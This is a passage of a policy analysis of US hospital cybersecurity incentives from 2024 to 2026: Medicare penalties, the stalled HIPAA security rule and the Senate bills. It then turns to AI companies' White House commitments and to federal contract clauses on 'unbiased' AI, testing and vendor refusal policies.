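Medicare would also find it hardest to penalise the hospitals that most needed help. A payment cut would leave a rural hospital near bankruptcy with less money for security and might contribute to its closure. Hospitals objected to the plan partly for this reason. The U.S. Senate bill would let HHS exempt hospitals for hardship, including bankruptcy, natural disaster and limited internet access, for up to five years in most cases. As in the records programme, such exemptions would keep the threat credible for other hospitals if HHS did not grant them too freely. The bill would also require CMS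 to publish the number of hospitals in each state that had not adopted the practices, which would show whether exemptions were hiding a widespread failure to adopt them.

Under the bill, a hospital could qualify as high-needs if it was rural, was the only hospital in its community, was in Puerto Rico, served Native Americans, or had an unusually high share of poor patients. These are mostly the same hospitals for which penalties work badly, so giving them the larger grant made sense, even if $400,000 would not have covered much.

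The words "up to" in the budget proposal also left room for CMS to improve the plan by reducing the penalty for each essential goal a hospital met. The hospital in the example would then lose $320,000 for missing one goal and the full $3.2 million for missing all ten. It would have a reason to adopt a second login factor even if it couldn't yet meet the other goals.

### What Medicare could do without Congress

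HFMA lists the hospital plan among the budget's legislative proposals, so it needed a new law. HHS already had some power to act without one. AHA's *HHS releases cybersecurity strategy for health care sector* (2023) reported that the concept paper proposed using that power to add cybersecurity requirements through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

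| Measure | Could HHS act alone? | What a hospital could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Make cybersecurity a condition of taking part in Medicare | Yes, by regulation | All its Medicare payments |
| Add security measures to the electronic records programme | Yes, within the limits of the records law | Three quarters of the market basket increase |
| Tighten the security rule for health data | Yes, by regulation | Fines, up to limits in law |
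| Pay the $1.3 billion in grants | No | Not applicable |
| Take the whole market basket increase, then a further 1% | No | $3.2 million, then about $4.2 million a year in the example |
| Raise the limits on fines for breaches | No | Larger fines |

The most far-reaching of these powers is the condition of participation, a federal health and safety rule that a hospital must meet to treat Medicare patients. CMS can add one through its normal process of proposing a rule and considering comments. It finalised a condition of participation in the fiscal 2025 rule that set hospitals' payment rates, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. CMS could therefore have used an established route to impose a cybersecurity condition on hospitals without a vote in Congress.

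Expulsion from Medicare is usually too severe to be a credible penalty for a missing security control. The government had run into this problem with psychiatric hospitals. By law, CMS must expel one after six months of failing to meet a condition of participation, even if the failure doesn't endanger patients. In the 2025 budget, the administration asked Congress to let CMS keep paying a psychiatric hospital that was following an approved correction plan. A cybersecurity condition would probably have worked similarly, with inspectors demanding corrections and expulsion as an unlikely last resort. That might be enough for a hospital that values its reputation, but it is a weaker incentive than a predictable loss of $3.2 million.

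CMS could also have used the records programme, which already takes three quarters of the market basket increase from hospitals that fail its requirements. That would be $2.4 million for the hospital in the example, a little less than the maximum the budget proposed for 2029. The programme had required a security risk analysis from the start, so adding multifactor authentication for electronic records would have been a modest extension. It is less clear whether the law would have let CMS penalise a hospital for failing to segment the network that runs its scanners, because the programme covers how hospitals use certified record systems.

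HHS's remaining option was to require specific controls by rewriting the security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the 1996 law behind the federal rules on health data. Mintz notes that HHS had raised this possibility in its concept paper. The rule also covers companies that handle patient data for hospitals, and Medicare's payment penalties would not apply to those companies directly.

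HIPAA's main weakness was enforcement. Fines depend on an investigation, usually of one organisation at a time, whereas Medicare can apply a payment cut to every hospital that fails to attest. CHIME (2024), an association of health technology executives, reports that the budget proposed $57 million for the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, $17 million more than in 2023. The budget also proposed that Congress raise the limits on fines and let the office work with the Justice Department to obtain court orders against violators.

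## What became of the hospital plan, 2024–2026

Under the federal plan, hospitals would have received their first cybersecurity grants in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. By December 2026, Congress had not enacted the grants or the Medicare penalties planned to start in fiscal 2029. HHS had also proposed adding specific security measures to the HIPAA rules, which it could do without a vote in Congress, but it had not finished that rule. Hospital groups opposed both efforts, although by autumn 2026 their main association was supporting a milder bill.

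### The hospitals' objections

The AHA, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, responded to the department's concept paper on the day it came out in December 2023. Its president, Rick Pollack, said hospitals had already invested billions of dollars in protecting patients and defending their networks. He argued that mandatory requirements would treat hospitals "as if they were at fault" for the crimes of sophisticated foreign hackers, who often work with the permission of hostile states. He said fines and Medicare cuts would take away money that hospitals needed for defence, and would not reach the technology companies and other vendors where many recent attacks had started.

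When HHS published its Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs) in January 2024, the American Hospital Association (AHA) supported them as voluntary measures and recommended that vendors adopt them too.

Under the proposed Medicare penalty, a hospital would lose money for lacking a practice such as multifactor authentication, whether or not anyone attacked it. If it had every listed practice in place, it would lose nothing even after a breach. Pollack was right that no organisation is immune to attack, but his point about blame would be a fair objection to a fine for suffering a breach, which the plan did not propose.

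The objection about money is stronger, though it doesn't apply to hospitals that can afford the practices, since they can avoid the penalty by adopting them. The difficulty, as with other Medicare penalties, is with poor and rural hospitals. CSC 2.0's *Healthcare Cybersecurity Needs a Check Up* (2024) notes that their patients are also at greater risk during an attack because the nearest alternative hospital tends to be farther away.

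### The attack on Change Healthcare

The objection about vendors was tested in February 2024, a month after HHS published the goals, when criminals attacked Change Healthcare with ransomware. Change processes claims, passing bills from hospitals and doctors to insurers. The attack disrupted the US health system for months and exposed the data of 190 million people (Greig, 2026, *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted by Change Healthcare*). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) calls it the largest breach of protected health data in US history.

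Even if the whole 2024 plan had been in force, Medicare could not have penalized Change by cutting payment rates, because those rates are for hospital care and Change was not a hospital. The essential goal on vendors would have helped little, because few hospitals could have inspected a company of that size or threatened to leave it, and none could have known how much of the system depended on it.

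Later breaches also support the AHA's position. Greig lists three disclosed in 2026, which affected 9.5 million people at the health data company Aesto, 3.7 million at the electronic records vendor CareCloud, and 2.8 million at Baylor Genetics. The AHA says most breaches of protected health data reported to the government came from hacks of providers other than hospitals, including outside service and software companies. But these figures measure stolen data, not delayed treatment. An attack that shuts down a hospital's own scanners and records may expose fewer people's data but endanger more patients.

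The Change attack is a good reason to cover vendors, but it does little to justify keeping security measures voluntary for hospitals. HIPAA already applied to Change, since its security rule covers claims clearinghouses and companies that handle patient data for others. That rule left much to each organisation's judgement, and HHS did little to check compliance. In November 2024 the department's inspector general found that HHS's oversight of HIPAA audits "was not effective at improving cybersecurity protections", according to MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections*. The attack is therefore evidence against a loosely worded, weakly enforced rule. It is little evidence about the voluntary goals, because they were only a month old at the time.

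### Could hospitals comply, and did they?

CHIME, the association of health technology executives, welcomed the goals but wanted funding for them. MacLean (2024) told a House committee on CHIME's behalf that the sector had made significant progress but needed "robust federal support" for the remaining work.

CHIME's *Cybersecurity Incentives and Penalties Under Consideration by Policymakers* (2024) reports a survey of CHIME members on whether they could meet all twenty goals without federal money if HHS made the goals compulsory. Thirty-three percent said yes, 40% said maybe and 27% said no.

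CHIME doesn't say how many members answered, when it asked them or how it chose them, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. The question also combined the ten essential goals with the ten harder ones, so an executive whose hospital could meet only the essential ones would probably have answered "maybe" or "no". Members also knew that their answers could help CHIME ask for funding. On the other hand, the smallest hospitals often have no senior technology executive to join such an association, so the survey may have missed many of those least able to comply.

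If the results are roughly right, giving every hospital the same grant would waste money on the third of hospitals that could manage without it. This supports the 2024 plan's choice to give high-needs hospitals more.

There is little evidence on what hospitals did after the goals came out. CHIME's *Censinet, KLAS and American Hospital Association Publish the 2025 Healthcare Cybersecurity Benchmarking* announced a study of 69 health care organisations that covered the CPGs and several other security frameworks. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that participants generally had strong email protection but significant gaps in medical device security. They also struggled to track their equipment and manage risks from vendors.

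Secure email is one of the essential goals, and a hospital can largely buy it as a product. Keeping track of its devices and vendors takes continuing work by staff, which may be why those areas lagged. The 69 organisations are few compared with the AHA's membership, and because they volunteered for the study, their security is probably better than average. The results also don't show whether the goals caused any of the hospitals' improvement.

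Small hospitals reported worse conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cybersecurity takes back seat at rural hospitals facing Medicaid cuts* describes a Black Book Research survey of 187 leaders at hospitals with fewer than 150 beds. In the survey, 73% said their hospitals lacked adequate defences, up from 61% in 2023, and 59% said they had no dedicated round-the-clock monitoring. These are leaders' opinions of their own hospitals, and the increase could reflect greater awareness or a different group of respondents. Still, the results suggest that publishing the goals was not enough.

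Many of these hospitals were putting off security improvements because they expected to lose Medicaid money. The 2025 budget law cut Medicaid by nearly $1 trillion, according to Mintz's *Health Care Policy In A Divided Government* (2026). Hospitals will bear only part of the cut, but even a small part would far exceed the $1.3 billion the 2024 plan offered them for cybersecurity.

### The HIPAA rule that HHS proposed

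HHS did use some of the money it already controlled to promote cybersecurity. In May 2024 it added cybersecurity activities to the terms of a preparedness grant for local health care coalitions, to which more than 90% of hospitals belong, as CHIME notes. CMS said that year that it intended to consider how the electronic records programme could promote good security, but it added nothing beyond the new attestation on managing risks.

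The department's most ambitious step was to rewrite the HIPAA security rule. It issued the proposal on 27 December 2024 and published it in the Federal Register on 6 January 2025. The existing rule divides its measures into "required" and "addressable" ones. An organisation can replace or omit an addressable measure if it documents why the measure is not reasonable in its case. The proposal would make almost all of them required. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, a fact sheet, lists the main duties:

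| Area | What the proposal would require |
|---|---|
| Logins | Multifactor authentication, with limited exceptions |
| Data | Encryption of patient data in storage and in transit, with limited exceptions |
| Networks | Segmentation, an inventory of equipment and a map of how patient data moves, updated at least yearly |
| Testing | A scan for vulnerabilities every six months and a simulated attack every year |
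| Recovery | Written procedures to restore certain lost systems and data within 72 hours |
| Proof of compliance | An audit at least once a year |
| Vendors | A yearly expert analysis and written certification that the required technical safeguards are in place |

The inventory, the segmented network and the security testing had been voluntary goals a year earlier. They were on the enhanced list, which the 2024 budget proposal would not have tied to penalties before 2031. HHS was now proposing to require them of every organisation that HIPAA covers, without offering grants. According to Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule*, organisations would have 240 days from the final rule's publication to comply.

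The proposal addressed the AHA's objection about vendors. A company like Change would have to certify its safeguards to its customers every year, and its own contractors would have to do the same for it. The company would have to notify customers within 24 hours of activating its contingency plan. A small hospital would no longer need the bargaining power to demand these terms. However, the fact sheet does not say that the expert who analyses a vendor's systems must be independent of the vendor, so the certificate might be little better than a self-assessment.

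HHS estimated that compliance would cost $9 billion in the first year. Beam and Brown (2026) report in *The HIPAA Security Rule Update is Delayed to July 2027* that the department estimated roughly $6 billion for each of the next four years, for a five-year total of about $33 billion. The estimate covers insurers, doctors and vendors as well as hospitals, so it can't be compared directly with the plan's $1.3 billion in hospital grants. But the rule would not have given any of these organisations help with the cost.

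The government's docket for HHS's *Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) shows 4,747 comments. In December 2025 CHIME led a group of more than 100 health care organisations that asked HHS to withdraw the proposal. CHIME had supported the voluntary goals less than two years before. The proposal aimed to bring HIPAA into line with those goals, among other guidelines, according to Mondaq's *HHS-OCR (Again) Delays Issuance Of Final HIPAA Privacy And Security Rules*. The group objected to the cost, the timetable and the fact that compliance would be mandatory.

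Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, answered the complaints about cost at a conference in March 2026. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* quotes her as saying "There's a very high cost of doing nothing", since a successful attack can lead to a ransom, repairs, lawsuits and a government investigation. That is a good reason for a hospital to spend money on security, but it doesn't help one that can't afford to. It also doesn't explain why a rule is needed, because a hospital that would bear all the losses from an attack should want to prevent one anyway. The better justification for a rule is that much of the harm falls on patients and neighbouring hospitals.

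Software companies had a narrower complaint. *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), from the EHR Association, the trade group for makers of electronic health record software, points out that the proposal calls for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Companies would have to guess how to comply, and investigators might judge similar systems differently. The association wants the rule to cite a set of voluntary practices that HHS developed with the industry. This would make compliance easier to verify, but HHS last updated the main documents in 2023, and a fixed reference to them could leave hospitals following outdated advice.

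### How the rule stalled

President Trump took office two weeks after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register and froze pending regulations on his first day. His administration neither withdrew the proposal nor adopted it. HHS missed its May 2026 target for finishing the rule. In the summer it moved the rule to the "long-term actions" section of the government's autumn 2026 regulatory agenda, with a new date of July 2027. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, explains that agencies use this section for rules they don't expect to act on within 12 months.

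The July 2027 date is an estimate, not a deadline, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes it as a sign that the department still intends to finish at least part of the rule. Stannard was less definite in March, when she said her office had not decided which of the proposals, if any, to adopt. The White House had published a cyber strategy that week saying that defence should not become "a costly checklist".

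In November 2026, HHS completed a separate rewrite of HIPAA's privacy rule, nearly six years after proposing it. The department called the new rule deregulatory and estimated that it would save $2.83 billion over five years, according to National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI*. So HHS finished a major HIPAA rule under this administration, but one that reduced costs. The security rule would have to overcome both industry opposition and the administration's dislike of regulation, unless HHS makes it much cheaper or Congress orders the department to act.

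### The bills in Congress

Congress considered several ways to make hospitals improve their security. Medicare can pay hospitals early when a cyberattack interrupts their income. In March 2024, a month after the Change attack, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have limited these early payments to providers that met minimum security standards, according to CHIME. The condition would have taken effect two years after the bill became law.

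This would have cost the government almost nothing, but the threat was not very credible. Medicare would have had to refuse a hospital that was running out of money during an attack, when closing would hurt patients most. A hospital that doubted it would ever be attacked would also have given the condition little weight.

On 21 September 2026 Warner and Senator Ron Wyden reintroduced the Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act, their 2024 bill with smaller Medicare penalties than the budget had proposed, as Muoio (2026), in *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance*, reports. National Law Review's *Congressional Action on Health Care Cybersecurity* says the new version keeps all of the original's substantive provisions. It also describes a rival bill, the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency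 Act, which had support from both parties:

| | Accountability Act | Resiliency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Wyden and Warner, Democrats | Bill Cassidy, a Republican, with Warner and two others |
| Who would have to comply | Organisations under HIPAA, including vendors that handle patient data | The same |
| Security measures | Minimum standards set by HHS, and stricter ones for organisations important to national security | Multifactor authentication, encryption, simulated attacks and other recognised practices |
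| Money | $1.3 billion for hospitals, with yearly fees on every organisation covered | Grants for nonprofit hospitals, rural clinics and some other providers |
| Penalties | Medicare cuts for hospitals, and HIPAA fines with no upper limit | HIPAA fines, reduced for organisations with good security practices |
| Position in December 2026 | Reintroduced in the Senate | Passed by the Senate and awaiting the House |

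Both bills would cover companies like Change, so they address the AHA's complaint about vendors better than the 2024 budget proposal did. Wyden and Warner's bill would put far more pressure on those companies because it removes the limits on fines and adds a penalty of up to $5,000 a day for failing to meet the audit and reporting requirements. Its yearly fees would also help fund HHS's oversight, which the inspector general had found ineffective. But hospitals would have to pay the fees too, so some would be returning part of their grants.

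Cassidy's bill relies more on rewards. In 2021 Congress allowed lighter penalties for organisations that had kept up recognised security practices for at least 12 months before a breach or an audit. The bill would require HHS to write regulations for this allowance within a year, which would give hospitals a reason to adopt good practices before anything went wrong. The incentive is small, though, for a hospital that doubts HHS will ever investigate it.

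The Senate health committee approved Cassidy's bill 22 to 1 in February 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Health Care Cybersecurity Reform* (2026). The full Senate passed it without opposition on 1 October. Greig reports that the AHA backed the bill and praised its grants but wanted it to be clearer about whether outside vendors would have to comply.

The AHA's support matters because the bill would require multifactor authentication and other measures, and in 2023 the association said it could not support mandatory requirements that treated hospitals as being at fault. It seems to have objected less to the mandate than to the Medicare cuts and the lack of funding. Lawmakers may therefore be able to win hospitals' agreement to a security requirement if they fund it, but so far they have won it only for a bill that omits the strongest penalty.

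The bill was unlikely to pass the House before the end of the year. A House subcommittee had included a House version of the bill in a hearing on 15 September (Holland & Knight, 2026), but House leaders of both parties did not respond when Greig asked about the Senate's bill. In late November, Franco expected Congress to do little on health care in its remaining weeks beyond extending expiring programmes (*What to Watch in Health Policy After the Midterms*, 2026). Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so without a House vote the sponsors would have to start again.

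Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. Mintz expects Wyden to lead the Senate Finance Committee, which handles Medicare, so he could at least give his own bill a hearing. But the Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and need 60 votes for most legislation, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats might persuade four Republicans to vote for grants to rural hospitals, but would probably find it harder to get four to vote to cut hospitals' Medicare payments.

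### A threat that depended on Congress

Hospitals had little reason to act on the 2024 plan until Congress passed it. For the hospital with $100 million a year in Medicare base payments, compliance would cost $10 million over five years and the proposed penalties would total $19 million. If it had to make a final decision in 2024 and cared only about the penalties, it would comply only if it thought the plan's chance of becoming law was above 53%.

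The hospital didn't have to decide in 2024. The penalties would not begin until October 2028, so it could wait for Congress to vote and still have time to install the equipment. If it moved early, it might spend its own money on something a grant would later have paid for. By announcing grants it could not yet deliver, the government may have given some hospitals a reason to delay.

The electronic records programme avoided this problem because Congress passed the bonuses and the penalties in the same law, so hospitals could plan around both. The 2024 plan copied the sequence of bonuses followed by penalties, but hospitals could not yet rely on either.

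HHS could make rules without Congress, but a new administration could stop or reverse them. The department had planned to propose the HIPAA rule by September 2024, but published the proposal only two weeks before the presidency changed hands. Repealing a final rule would normally have required another round of rulemaking, but the new administration could leave a proposal unfinished without having to defend a decision to drop it.

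New York State, which had more direct leverage over its hospitals than HHS did, adopted a cybersecurity regulation for them and paired it with state funding. The state could impose security requirements because hospitals need its license to operate, and it could fund upgrades from its own budget, whereas HHS needed Congress for the grants. The funding also answers part of the AHA's case, since a hospital that receives help with the cost has less reason to complain that a mandate drains its budget. But a state's authority over hospitals does not extend to a national claims processor.

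## AI developers: from the 2023 commitments to federal contract terms

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House about the safety and security of their models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were voluntary, like the goals HHS published for hospitals, and the White House did not set a penalty for breaking them or a way to monitor compliance. Federal agencies have since begun to write AI terms into their contracts, but those terms mostly protect government data, and only a few overlap with the 2023 commitments.

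The original commitments covered only new models more powerful than any already released. When the second group signed, the White House changed the threshold to the signing company's own most powerful model. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

### How well the companies kept their commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator its own documents showed it had met, and leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

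The average company scored 53%. OpenAI had the highest score at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The results also varied widely by commitment:

| Commitment | What the companies' documents showed |
|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack the model to find dangers ("red-teaming") | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the commitment lists |
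| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | All joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Protect model weights | Average score 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average score 34.4%; eight companies scored zero |
| Mark AI-made sound and images | Average score 92.2%, partly because companies that made neither got the points anyway |
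| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | All reported capabilities |
| Research risks to society | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate people about it | None showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The paper gives two averages for the commitment to protect them, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators, which limits the average to 20.8%.

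A low score means that the researchers found no published evidence, though the company may still have acted. Only the commitment on public reporting promised any publication, and a company that protects its model weights well has a security reason not to describe how. Security doesn't explain missing evidence of rewards for reporting flaws, because those rewards only work if outsiders know about them. The companies scored best where they had a commercial reason to act. For example, all of them described what their models could do, which helps to sell the models.

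The study doesn't establish whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of their yes-or-no judgements, whereas two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments such as "advancing privacy", which don't specify an action. A contracting officer who copied that phrase into a contract would also struggle to prove that a supplier had breached it.

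Companies can also withdraw their promises. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more capable models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of a company policy that Anthropic was free to change, not one of the eight White House commitments.

### Three rounds of purchasing memos

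The White House budget office can influence AI companies more directly, because it tells federal agencies what to require when they buy. In 2024, under President Biden, it issued memos on how agencies should use and buy AI, with extra safeguards for systems that could affect people's rights or safety. As with the software attestation, a new president could undo these memos just by issuing new ones. The Trump administration rescinded and replaced them on 3 April 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff.

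The replacements, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, still single out "high-impact" systems. The Energy Department's letter defines these as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health, safety and civil rights. M-25-22 also directs agencies to prefer American-made AI and to stop vendors from training their commercial products on government data without permission.

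The third round came in December 2025 with M-26-04, which carried out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The memo by the budget office's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, applies to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It requires agencies to write two "unbiased AI principles" into every new solicitation or order for one:

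- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The vendor must supply, at minimum, an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. This is a light burden for a large developer, which usually writes the first three anyway. It may be harder for a reseller, which depends on the developer to share the information.

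An agency that wants more assurance can ask how the vendor trained the model, which outputs its safety filters block and how the model scored on tests of bias. One such test compares the answers to paired prompts, such as a request for a speech praising a Republican senator and a request for the same speech about a Democrat. The test is easy to run and repeat, but the result depends on which pairs the tester chooses. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) quotes researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who consider true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". It also reports some experts' view that the directive is a way for the administration to control what people can learn from AI tools.

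M-26-04 directs agencies to identify the relevant terms as "material to eligibility and payment". Under *Escobar*, that label would not settle a False Claims Act case, and an agency that kept paying for a chatbot after its staff had reported biased answers would have trouble arguing that neutrality was material to payment. Vought instead presents the label as support for ending a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

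The memo leaves several gaps. It exempts national security systems, AI that a contractor uses only for its own administration, and models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence. Existing contracts need to change only where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office's director extends it. Terms already in a contract would presumably stay until the parties removed them.

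### The Energy Department's clause and the Pentagon's templates

The Energy Department turned M-26-04 into a contract clause in May 2026. Under the clause, compliance with the principles and the disclosure duties are "conditions of the Government's obligation to accept deliverables" and pay for them. This makes neutrality a condition of payment in the fullest sense, and the penalties come in steps:

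1. The department sends the vendor a written notice of non-compliance.
2. The vendor gets a set period to correct the problem at its own expense.
3. If it fails, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the system, or record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation.
4. The department can also terminate the contract.

A bad evaluation can hurt a vendor in later bids, so even a vendor with a small contract has something to lose. The steps also let the department respond to a minor lapse without cancelling a system its staff depend on, which makes enforcement more credible.

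The vendor must check every year that the system still complies, and must pass the clause on to subcontractors at every level. It is unclear who designs the bias tests. The clause calls for evaluations on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which could mean that either the vendor or the government writes them.

The disclosure term also covers more than neutrality, since the department can ask the vendor to describe its pre-deployment red-teaming and the safety policies that shape the model's behaviour. But the vendor has to describe only the tests it performed. If it never checked whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, it could say so without breaching the term, though the department would then know about the gap. The accompanying letter, however, requires tests of a system's accuracy, bias, security and robustness before staff start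 using it.

For now, the clause doesn't apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, where much of its scientific work happens. The department found it too complicated to apply the policy to research and promised further guidance.

The Defense Department took a looser approach. On 20 October 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent buyers a set of templates, according to The Vanguard USA, citing DefenseScoop. One helps the office that needs the AI decide which documents to request, another provides wording for the solicitation, and a third provides contract terms.

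According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the templates treat the principles as material and apply to subcontractors. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about outputs that may violate the principles. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the executive order and M-26-04 is mandatory, but he let buyers adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase.

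That flexibility makes sense in a department that buys both office chatbots and battlefield software, but two vendors selling similar products could face different terms. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the guidance's broad language could lead to uneven enforcement and deter smaller firms from bidding. The CMMC programme faced a similar complaint about inconsistent interpretation, even though its 110 controls were far more specific than a term like "truth-seeking".

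### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other agencies buy, so a single GSA clause can apply to vendors across the government. Alston & Bird lists the contracts GSA intended its AI clause to cover, including the Federal Supply Schedule, GSA's standing catalogue of commercial products and services. GSA issued a first draft of the clause in March 2026, a second in June and the final text on 28 September.

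| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The government buys AI capabilities | An LLM processes government data | An LLM is a material feature of the purchase, and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Who else is covered | Anyone who provides or runs the AI, with the contractor responsible for them | Four kinds of company, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
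| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | No ban on foreign components | Contractors must make the most use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to comply with the unbiased AI principles | Detailed mandatory duties | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Refusals under a vendor's own policies | Banned | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |

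GSA published the March draft as part of a routine update to its schedule contracts and initially gave the public two weeks to comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Tillipman had warned that rules made through contracts can escape outside scrutiny, and this one could have if contractors had not objected so strongly. GSA published the June draft in the Federal Register and held a listening session in July. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports more than 75 comments over the summer.

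The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", an exception to GSA's regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or puts it into a formal rule. GSA has promised to begin that rulemaking. A future administrator could drop the deviation much more easily than a rule.

The June draft would impose duties on developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including companies with no part in the main contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) said that passing these duties down the supply chain, known as flow-down, was unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their model's weights for anyone to use. Nvidia argued that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

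GSA largely accepted that argument. As Mondaq (2026) describes the final clause, an integrator that runs a developer's model on its own servers would not have to pass the data terms on to the developer if the developer never sees the government's data. That is a sensible way to protect data but a poor way to make a model safe, because the developer decides how to train the model and when to test it, whether or not it handles a customer's files.

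The final clause also does not apply when the contractor uses an LLM only for its own internal work. An accounting firm that drafts emails with a chatbot would not be covered unless the government was also buying the chatbot.

**Incident reporting.** All three versions set a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents. The final clause applies it only to incidents that affect the contracted LLM and may compromise government data. A contractor that has already reported to FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme, can send the contracting officer that report if it contains substantially the same information as the clause requires.

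Contractors must also report their own material violations within 72 hours of actually learning of them, according to MeriTalk. Because the deadline runs from actual knowledge, a contractor that avoids checking its subcontractors may never trigger it, though its recklessness could still make it liable under the False Claims Act.

**Testing.** The government can run automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. This gives GSA a check on compliance that the Defense Department lacked when it relied on contractors' self-reported scores. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would also let the agency keep its test questions secret, making it hard for a vendor to prepare only for the test, as the records vendor eClinicalWorks allegedly did.

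Automated tests can't show whether a vendor secretly trains its next model on government data. The government must rely on the contractor's records, subcontractors' attestations and whistleblowers to find that out. The right to test will also do little if GSA lacks the staff or skill to use it.

The government can suspend the LLM "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the vendor may also have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The cap makes this risk predictable for a small vendor, which would lose at most another $500,000 on a $2 million order.

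### The ban on refusals

The most contentious term in the March draft said the AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A developer that forbids using its model for mass surveillance, for example, could not have enforced that rule against a federal customer with a lawful purpose. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared soon after the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in a dispute over the company's limits on military use.

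GSA wrote that the ban did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a model trained to decline certain requests could have kept declining them. The ban would mainly have affected restrictions around the model, such as filters and usage policies. Only three months earlier, M-26-04 had required vendors to hand over their acceptable use policies, and the draft would have stopped them from acting on parts of those policies.

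GSA removed the ban in June, according to the Wiley law firm's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, and neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk mentions it in describing the final terms. The clause still overrides any vendor policy that conflicts with it, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But without the ban, a vendor's policy against particular uses is much less likely to conflict with the clause. An agency that dislikes such a policy can suspend the system or buy another.

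By contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January 2026 memo, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, that his department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered standard "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts within 180 days and made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A commentator in the same piece asked what objectivity means for a model that recommends targets.

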